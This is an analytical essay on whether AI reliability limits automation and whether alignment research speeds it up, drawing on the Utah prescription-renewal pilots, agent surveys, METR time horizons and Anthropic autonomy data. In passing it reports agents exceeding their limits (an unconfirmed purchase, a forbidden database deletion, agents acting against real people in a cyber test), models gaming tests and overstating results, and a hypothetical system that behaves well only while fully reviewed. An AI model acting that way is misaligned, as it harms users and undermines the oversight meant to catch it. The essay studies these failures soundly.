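# Reliability, Alignment Research and the Pace of Automation

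## What does it mean for reliability to be the binding constraint?

Companies, hospitals and public bodies use AI systems for many tasks in which a person still checks the result before it takes effect. This checking takes time and money, and a common reason for it is that the systems make errors, flatter their users, overstate what they have done or act without good sense. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, addresses several of these faults. Some researchers have argued that if these faults are why a person still checks the work, fixing them will lead organisations to let the systems act alone sooner. Some people may then lose their jobs, and AI development itself may speed up. The argument uses the economic idea of a binding constraint and depends on the claim that reliability is that constraint.

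### A prescription renewal in Utah

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system in Utah that renews prescriptions. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The system compares the prescription with the latest electronic record, then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

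For the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor must review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The system seems to do the task well. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting both reviews, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the system declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of cases. The sample is small and the doctors work for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review. Slides from the State of Utah show that the reviewers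 agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other.

Seven months after the partnership began, a doctor still signed off on every prescription renewal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents, but every request still needed a practitioner's authorization.

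### Capability, reliability and three ways to go wrong

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and most benchmarks measure it. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That average is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the same patient would get the same plan on a second attempt, or whether the system's stated confidence was lower in the four or so cases where the plans differed.

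Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does a task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to split it into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result each time the same task is run. Robustness means continuing to work well when a tool fails or a user rephrases the request. Predictability means that the system's confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures do little damage.

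Two equally capable agents can differ greatly in reliability. In a hypothetical example, two agents each complete 80% of a set of ten tasks. One always completes the same eight and fails the same two, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any given task. For a task with success rate p over repeated runs, Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2p − 1)², which equals 1 when the outcome never varies and 0 when success and failure are equally likely. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. A manager can give the two tasks the first agent always fails to a person and leave the other eight unchecked, but someone has to check all of the second agent's work.

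The same researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on a simulated customer-service test and barely at all on a test of general assistant work. Calibration (how closely stated confidence matches success) and rule-following had improved noticeably, but consistency had improved very little. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about AI agents in general, but the result is enough to show that greater capability does not automatically make agents reliable.

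Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. A perfectly reliable system can lack it. Suppose training had left a renewal system aiming to maximise renewals, and it followed the medical guidelines strictly while doctors reviewed every case, then applied them more loosely once the doctors began checking only a sample. Its record from the first phase would look excellent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

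Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a patient might mention dizziness but then insist that the tablets are fine, and the system drops the matter and approves a 90-day supply. It has the medical knowledge to do better, and would have called a doctor if a less insistent patient had reported the same symptoms. Because the errors follow the user's wishes, the user is poorly placed to catch them.

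An agent shows poor judgment when it competently carries out an action it should not have taken. Operator, an agent from OpenAI, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. These categories of failure overlap, and one could fairly call the Replit deletion a failure of alignment, since the instruction was explicit. They are still worth distinguishing because a method that fixes one may not fix another.

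### What it takes for a constraint to bind

A constraint is binding if loosening it slightly, with everything else fixed, changes the outcome. A bakery with one busy oven and ten idle mixers would gain a lot from a second oven but nothing from an eleventh mixer.

Economists express this as a shadow price. Let V(b) be the best result an organisation can reach when some limit is set at b. The shadow price of the limit is the derivative dV/db, the gain from loosening it by one unit. The limit binds if its shadow price is positive. If it is zero, loosening the limit would not improve the result.

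The Utah pilot shows that reliability is not always the binding constraint. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Before the waiver, even a flawless system could not legally have renewed prescriptions without a doctor, so for that outcome the shadow price of reliability was zero and the shadow price of legal permission was positive. Reliability did not become the binding constraint immediately after the waiver either, because Doctronic's first 250 patients get a doctor's review however good the system is.

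Reliability comes closer to being the binding constraint in a second Utah agreement, with Legion, a company that uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. Its system must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests, which doctors review in advance, and more than 99% over the next 1,000 before it moves on to monthly sampling, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce. This is a deployment threshold, the level of reliability at which an organisation lets a system act without review. A system stuck at 97% would benefit greatly from two more percentage points. But the measure is flawed, because a second doctor might not reach 98% either if doctors disagree with each other as often as they disagreed with Doctronic's system.

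Some of the resistance has little to do with error rates. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, partly because patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. If the renewal visit is valuable because it lets a doctor reconsider the treatment, even a system that follows the renewal guidelines without error does not replace it.

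Reliability can be the binding constraint on whether a system acts alone, yet hardly matter for whether people use it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant but still too unreliable to replace the person who reviews its work.

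### When review stops paying for itself

For an organisation that is free to choose, a short calculation gives the error rate at which it should stop paying for review. Let e be the system's error rate, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, h the cost of one review, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Without review, each piece of work carries an expected loss of

eL.

With review, the organisation pays for the reviewer and still suffers the errors that slip through:

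h + (1 − d)eL.

Leaving the work unreviewed is cheaper when eL < h + (1 − d)eL. Subtracting (1 − d)eL from both sides leaves deL < h. The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, the right side is what the reviewer costs, and dividing by dL gives the rule: drop review when

e < h/(dL).

If a review costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $500, the threshold error rate is 4/(0.8 × 500), or 1%. These figures are illustrative and unrelated to Utah.

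| Error rate | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $15.00 | $7.00 | Review |
| 1% | $5.00 | $5.00 | Equal |
| 0.8% | $4.00 | $4.80 | No review |

The threshold varies widely with the cost of an uncaught error and the cost of review. If an uncaught error costs $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. If the loss stays at $500 but the review needs a specialist at $20, it rises to 5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same condition for software that reads financial documents, but it takes the error rate left after review as given, whereas the rule above sets it at (1 − d)e. The paper concludes from this that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a form.

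The rule implies that reliability can improve for years without the people who do the checking noticing, and then matter all at once. Cutting the error rate from 3% to 1.5% saves the organisation money but leaves the reviewer in place, while the much smaller cut from 1.1% to 0.9% removes the reviewer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a richer model, in which a worker decides both whether to hand a task to AI and how deeply to check it, from a quick look to an independent recomputation. Abrupt shifts in behaviour are a general feature of such models when checking takes time or effort.

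Dropping review also changes who bears the cost of errors. At a 3% error rate with review, the errors that get through cost $3 per item on average. At 0.8% without review, they cost $4. The error rate has fallen by almost three quarters and the organisation's total cost has fallen from $7 to $4, yet the people affected by the errors suffer more harm. They are better off only once the error rate is below 0.6%. Higher volume can make this worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

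Several quantities that the algebra treats as fixed can change. Inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* notes, so d may fall as e falls. If the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, the threshold doubles to 2%, and an organisation may stop reviewing a system with a 1.5% error rate because review catches too few errors to justify its cost. The price of review can also change. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the supply of AI labour grows with computing power while the supply of human oversight cannot keep up, which would make human checking scarcer and presumably more expensive. An AI checker is cheap, but it will miss errors that come from blind spots it shares with the system it checks.

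The loss L depends on whose losses are counted. A firm that bears only $100 of each $500 loss faces a threshold of 5%, so it will drop review at a 3% error rate, even though review would save society $8 an item. Utah's agreements leave patients free to sue, which moves the firm's L back towards the full loss.

Lastly, somebody has to know the error rate, e. If 250 renewals in a row contain no errors, a standard statistical bound (three divided by the number of cases, at 95% confidence) still allows a true error rate of up to 1.2%, which is above the 1% threshold in the example. Getting under that threshold would take about 300 clean cases, and an organisation with a stricter threshold needs thousands. Early on, part of a reviewer's job is to measure the error rate, and a person may stay in the loop because that rate is unknown, even when it is low.

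### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument that alignment research hastens automation, to a harmful degree, runs as follows.

1. Unreliability keeps people in the loop.
2. Alignment research reduces that unreliability.
3. Firms would not have fixed the same faults as soon by themselves.
4. Deployment without review then comes sooner.
5. Sooner is on balance worse.

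The conclusion is that some alignment research has a downside that any estimate of its value should include. This conclusion depends on all five premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

People may be kept in the loop for reasons other than errors, as the licensing board's letter suggests, although unreliability was the most common concern in a survey of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic. Alignment research may target faults that reviewers of prescriptions or invoices never encounter, such as deception by far more capable systems. Deployment may stall even after the faults are gone, because the law or the next slow approval process becomes the limit. Earlier automation may also be good, for instance for patients in parts of rural Utah with too few doctors.

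The premise about firms is awkward for the argument because the more tightly reliability binds, the more a firm stands to earn by fixing it, and the less likely outside researchers are to make the difference. Suppose a firm handles a million items a year with the costs in the table. Moving from a 3% error rate with review to 0.8% without review saves it $3 an item, or $3 million a year, and it would pay up to that much for the improvement. The argument is strongest where the fix is worth a lot to firms but hard for any one of them to produce or keep to itself, as with basic methods that anyone can copy once published.

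### Where the argument comes from

The idea took shape among people worried about advanced AI, and it was originally more about timelines (the time left until AI matches or exceeds people at most tasks) than about jobs. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Andrew Critch (2024) claimed that advances in AI safety and alignment "almost always" shorten timelines. He argued that when companies find a better way to make a system do what people want, they use it almost at once to ship products faster and raise profits, and they also use it to build better tools for their own developers. Critch, who had discussed deployment thresholds in 2020, offered this as a judgment from long observation of the field and gave no measurements.

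Others have drawn different lessons from similar premises. The forum post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, who saw a "danger that alignment work advances timelines" and suggested that researchers be careful about whom they share it with and perhaps avoid some kinds altogether. The essay *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment* predicts that pressure from press coverage, employees and governments will prevent companies from releasing powerful models with unsolved alignment problems, and gives this as a reason to be more optimistic about AI risk.

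David Krueger's talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* described a "ditch of danger" between poor and good alignment. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful while it is still untrustworthy. The incentive to deploy it is then huge, because the developer collects the profit while everyone shares the risk. In the review rule, this means the developer's L is far smaller than the world's.

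Critch did not tell researchers to stop. He wrote that shortening timelines can sometimes make humanity safer, for example by using up spare computing power before a more dangerous system could exploit it. He also wrote that whether a technical advance helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

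## What keeps people in the loop today?

The first premise, that unreliability keeps people in the loop, is about what organisations do now, so it can be tested against systems already in use. The most detailed evidence is on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps and can use tools such as databases and web browsers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users and surveyed 306 practitioners across 26 fields, from banking to construction, between April and November 2025.

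### What the builders of agents report

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the top challenge in developing agents and that people remain closely involved in running them. Each of their main figures uses only some of the 306 responses, because only 86 respondents described a system in production or in a pilot, and respondents could skip any question.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than 5 | 60 deployed systems |
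| 74% of teams have people check the output, 52% use another AI model as a judge, 42% use fixed rules | 31 deployed systems, several answers allowed |
| 38% rank "core technical performance" as the biggest challenge, 17% compliance and user trust, 3% transparency and governance | 29 deployed systems |
| 80% of agents follow a workflow that people laid out in advance | 20 interviewed teams |

Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as agents that depend primarily on human evaluation. But respondents could choose several methods, so the figure means only that 23 of 31 used human checks, often alongside something else. The 38% is 11 people, and the category they chose covers speed, scale and computing costs as well as reliability. The sample also leaves out projects that never reached a pilot. If a hospital's lawyers vetoed an agent before the pilot, the survey missed it, so the low scores for compliance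 and governance probably understate how often the law limits the use of agents.

The interviews help explain why people stay in the loop. One team's agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and flags risks, always in that order. Its mistakes come to light only later, as a financial loss or a delay for the patient. Coding agents are unusual because their work can be checked quickly by compiling the program and running its tests. Without such a check, the reviewer is also the team's only way to measure errors. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and experts' opinions.

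The cap on steps makes sense if errors accumulate. Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and one bad step ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.98, a 10-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step task only 36% of the time. To complete 50 steps 82% of the time, the agent would need q = 0.996, which means cutting its error rate per step by four fifths. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it explains why a team might have a person check the work after 10 steps rather than 50.

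Such agents reached production mostly because their builders limited the damage an error could do. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. An agent investigating a software outage, for example, can write a report and propose a fix, but an engineer has to carry it out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, a copy of the live system. Over half of the surveyed agents mainly serve the company's own employees, who can catch a mistake before it reaches a customer.

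The agents are still useful despite these limits. Interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. As with coding assistants, reliability problems limited what the agents did alone far more than they limited adoption. Pan and colleagues suspect that human checking may remain as a deliberate design choice even after the models improve.

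### Whether reliability has risen

The interviewed teams used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken. If poor reliability held those agents back, it matters how much reliability has improved since then.

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability with twelve metrics under four headings. Consistency covers the outcome, the sequence of actions and the computing resources used. To test robustness, they make tools fail at random 20% of the time, rename and reorder database fields, and reword the instructions in five ways. Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under one of these disturbances divided by its normal accuracy.

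Predictability is measured by asking the agent, after each task, how confident it is that it succeeded. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent that fails a task loses 0.81 on it if it was 90% confident and 0.36 if it was 60% confident. For safety, an AI judge reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. The overall reliability score averages the first three headings and leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare disasters.

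The same researchers maintain Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which also shows the small gains they found over 24 months of model releases. The listed agents range in accuracy from 17% to 80%, but in overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. On the test of open-ended assistant work, the 2026 models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Part of that flatness comes from how the score is calculated. The agent with 17% accuracy gets 0.80 for consistent outcomes, almost as much as the 0.85 of the agent with 80% accuracy, because failing every time counts as consistent. Robustness compares an agent with itself, so a weak agent can score close to the maximum, and that third of the total has little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues separated reliability from accuracy on purpose, which is reasonable for their question. But an organisation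 deciding whether to drop review cares about the share of results that are wrong, and that share has fallen a lot.

The more worrying result for anyone hoping to reduce review concerns discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it completed than about one it failed, so a coin flip would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have an AI judge score each answer, send the doubtful ones to experts and spot-check the rest. That saves labour only if the doubtful answers are more likely to be wrong. With a signal as weak as 0.54, checking the least confident fifth of the work would catch little more than a fifth of the errors, and a firm would be nearly back to choosing between checking everything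 and checking nothing.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

A second way to track reliability is to measure how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls these lengths the 50% and 80% time horizons. They measure how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can run by itself.

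*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR figures that gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, compared with 4.6 times for the older o3 (92 minutes and 20 minutes).

Few firms would let an agent act unreviewed at 80% success, and METR's method allows a rough guess at stricter levels. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of task length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which is 3.3 times as far from even odds on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5's horizon at 50% success was 5.5 times its horizon at 80%, so it would be 5.5 to the power 3.3, or about 280, times its horizon at 99%. That puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR publishes no such figure, because measuring it would take many more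 tasks, and very short ones.

The 50% horizon has grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though METR had so few tasks of that length that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. It describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, which means that the 50% horizon has stayed a roughly constant multiple of the 80% horizon while the gap between them in hours has grown.

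Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the straight line fits poorly in places. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. This makes the half-minute estimate above very rough. It also suggests that models could raise their 80% horizons quickly up to half an hour, but that each doubling after that would take a larger improvement.

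Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times the one seen at OpenAI and 41 times the one seen at Google. Some of that difference must come from comparing tidy software problems with messy research, but most people are paid to do messy work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

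All this supports the first premise for work that needs judgment or a very low error rate. The support is weaker for short, well-defined tasks, where models have become good enough that something else may be limiting their use.

### Trust and habit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%.

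Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out. If model ability alone limited turn length, new models should have produced jumps. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

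The study supports that conclusion only in part. Anthropic compares turns of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and it concedes that the two aren't directly comparable. The bigger problem is that METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate, and a user whose agent fails half the time has good reason to check on it sooner. The people who reach 750 sessions also aren't a random sample of beginners, since those who found the agent untrustworthy have presumably stopped using it. And Anthropic sells the product, so it gains if customers hand over more work.

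Even so, error rates alone don't easily explain the pattern, because new and experienced users can choose from the same models but supervise them differently. One reason could be trust, meaning a belief about the error rate that changes with evidence. By the rule of three from the previous section, someone who has seen 50 sessions without a serious error can rule out only error rates above 6%. After 750 such sessions, they can rule out rates above 0.4%. A cautious person could therefore sensibly check everything at first and very little later, even if the agent had not improved.

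Habit, unlike distrust, can persist regardless of the evidence. Some users probably keep approving each action because that is the default, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may be people adjusting the settings to their taste. Anthropic's data can't separate habit from distrust, but an experiment could do so by giving some new users auto-approval from the start. If they switched it off, that would point to distrust, and if they left it on, that would point mostly to the default.

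Whether people stay in the loop from lack of trust or from habit affects the argument about alignment research. If they don't trust a model, making it more reliable won't speed up deployment until they find out that it is more reliable, so good evidence about a model could bring deployment forward more than a better model would. A product manager who changes a default setting could have a larger effect than better evidence or a better model if people stay in the loop out of habit.

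Errors are still part of the reason people stay in the loop. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

### Security, integration, law and customers

Agents read emails, web pages and documents, and an attacker can plant instructions in them. This is a separate limit from ordinary reliability because the attacker chooses the input. An agent might mishandle only one message in ten thousand in normal use, but an attacker who finds that kind of message can send it repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues exclude such attacks from their twelve metrics, so an agent could score well on all of them and still be unsafe to leave alone with a company inbox.

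The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put correctness ahead of security for now, largely because read-only access and internal use already limit the risk. Yet where survey respondents answered the question, 69% of agents retrieve confidential data. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it and found that the agent could sometimes get around them. Security may well become the next constraint once firms want agents that can change records or deal with people outside the firm.

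Integration is also slow and costly. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 built their own software around the model, often to connect it to company systems that no standard product fits. Teams tune prompts and tests to one model's behaviour, so switching to a better model can break a working agent. At least one team kept old models running alongside new ones for that reason. Because reliability depends on the whole system, an improvement in the model may take a long time to make the agent more reliable. But integration mainly delays the use of an agent, and doesn't explain why a person checks the work of one that is already running.

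Liability rarely forbids unreviewed work, but it makes errors more expensive for the firm. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only a few hundred dollars, so a chatbot that misstates fares may still be worth running, but one that misstates drug doses would not be. Liability therefore raises how reliable a system must be before a firm will use it without human review, whereas a law that requires a person applies however reliable the system is.

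Customers' preference for people is the hardest of these limits to measure, because customers who ask for a person may just want a better answer. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one, and its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality. That looks more like a reliability problem than a preference for people. The preference is probably more genuine in therapy, teaching and care, where customers are partly paying for the person.

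### Robotaxis and radiology

Robotaxis show how one limit on automation can give way to another. For years it was unclear whether the cars were safe enough, and finding out took a great deal of driving. Road crashes in the US kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it does no worse. Injuries are more common, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, than expected of human drivers in the same cities.

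That record did not remove the driver everywhere. In August 2025 New York City allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel, because state law required a driver to keep a hand on it. More reliable software could not have removed the human there, or in Utah before the waiver.

Permits still depend partly on a company's safety record and on whether regulators believe it. Building a record good enough to enter a market may take years. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information.

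Radiologists have stayed in the loop even though AI tools for radiology have become accurate. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 900 AI-enabled devices for radiology, and that year American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology.

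In the Swedish MASAI trial of over 100,000 women, AI took over much of the second reader's work in breast cancer screening, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software scored every image and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The reading workload fell by 44%, and radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers than those in the control group.

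That first reader remains for three reasons. A missed cancer does so much harm that very few errors are tolerable. Most tools look for particular findings, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong, compare it with earlier scans and discuss it with the doctor who ordered them. Someone also has to sign the report and answer for it. Better accuracy would weaken the first reason but do little about the other two, so radiology supports the premise less clearly than it might seem from the trial's numbers.

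### When checking costs too much

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people may leave the loop while AI's work is still unreliable, because checking it costs too much.

Automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and data grow, but verifying the result still takes a lot of experienced people's time. Early commercial success came in areas where checking takes seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. As agents take on longer and more consequential jobs, the range of tasks they can do cheaply grows faster than the range people have time to check.

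Catalini, Hui and Wu sort work into four zones by these two costs:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm that checks everything falls behind one that doesn't. The second firm keeps the gains, while other people bear much of the harm from output that looks right on the available measures but isn't what anyone wanted. Deploying unverified work becomes rational for each firm, even if it is bad for all of them together. The review rule gives the same result. In the previous section's example, a reviewer prevents $12 of losses per item at a 3% error rate, so a firm will stop reviewing once a review costs more than $12, even if the AI hasn't improved.

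The supply of people who can check AI's work may shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer of them will become experts who can judge it. Meanwhile, the remaining experts write down what they know, and firms use that to train the systems that replace them.

The evidence for this model's predictions is mixed so far. The clearest support comes from Anthropic's study, which found that humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If people stayed in the loop mainly because agents make errors, we would expect more supervision on harder tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is close to what Catalini, Hui and Wu would predict. But involvement could also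 be lower because complex tasks attract experienced users, or because a compiler comes with tests that can replace human checks.

The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly restricted the agent and kept the expert when they couldn't easily verify the output. These were identifiable companies in fields like insurance and banking, with their own money and reputation at risk, and most of them were using agents to help expensive professionals they were already paying. A small firm selling automated advice to strangers has weaker reasons to be careful.

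### Which limit binds in which work

Several limits keep people in the loop, and they differ enough between kinds of work to affect the rest of the argument.

| Kind of work | Limit that seems to bind | What would take the person out |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance approvals, customer service and other office work with no quick test | Reliability, and the difficulty of measuring it | Fewer errors, and evidence that errors are few |
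| Routine coding with good automated tests | Trust and default settings | Experience, or a different default |
| Driving in cities that don't yet allow driverless cars | Law | A permit |
| Reading medical scans | Reliability for rare and costly errors, then responsibility for the report | Far fewer missed findings, and a change in who may sign |
| Agents that act on messages from strangers | Security | A defence that holds against deliberate attack |
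| Long tasks that few people can afford to check | The cost of review, which pushes people out | Nothing further, if competition is strong enough |

The premise fits the first row best. Firms are often legally free to automate this work, a person can still check it affordably, and errors cost the firm enough to make checking worthwhile. This category is also large and includes much of what Pan and colleagues found agents doing in finance and corporate services. In the last row, more reliable AI would have the opposite of the feared effect, because the person is leaving the loop anyway and fewer errors would make the unchecked work less harmful.

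## Which failures does alignment research fix, and would firms fix them anyway?

If an insurer has to keep a person checking paperwork because an AI agent makes errors, it will pay for an agent that makes fewer, so AI companies have a commercial reason to fix the fault. Alignment research on the same fault might bring the fix forward by years or by a few weeks. The premise that firms would not have fixed these faults as soon by themselves therefore has to be assessed separately for each fault. Whether it holds depends largely on whether customers notice the fault and will pay to get rid of it.

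### Six faults and their customers

| Fault | Do customers notice it? | Do they pay to get rid of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Usually, if they can check the answer | Yes |
| Overstated results | Often late, or only after an audit | Yes, once it has cost them something |
| Gaming of tests | In their own work, sooner or later; in published scores, rarely | Partly |
| Poor judgment | Yes, after an accident | Yes, if the damage is expensive |
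| Sycophancy | Often not | Some businesses do, but many private users prefer the fault |
| Misbehaviour when unobserved | Hardly ever | Only if they fear it without seeing it |

Factual errors are the easiest case. A tax rate can be checked against the correct one, so customers complain about mistakes and rival companies can advertise a lower error rate. Firms would therefore work on factual errors even without alignment research.

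An agent overstates its results when it reports more than it has done. If a coding agent reports that every test passes after skipping two of them, a programmer can find out in minutes. But a manager who asks for a summary of 400 contracts and gets one that covers only 350 may not find out for a year. Both customers want an honest report, but the firm selling the agent gets credit for honesty only where somebody checks, so this fault should last longest in work that is hard to verify.

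Gaming a test means passing it without doing the task it was meant to measure, for example by editing the test file. Customers dislike it when a model does this in their own software, but AI companies also compete on benchmark scores, and a model that games a benchmark looks better when it is announced. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models trying to cheat on its evaluations. It treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitoring may miss some attempts, and an ordinary buyer would presumably miss more.

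Poor judgment usually comes to light through accidents. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests to tighten security, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. A company that could lose a database through an agent's poor judgment will pay for an agent that stops and asks first, but it can't easily tell which agent that is. If a disastrous action happens once in 100,000 tasks, the rule of three means a seller would need about 300,000 clean tasks to show that its agent does better. Firms therefore have good reason to fix common mistakes of judgment but much less reason to fix very rare ones.

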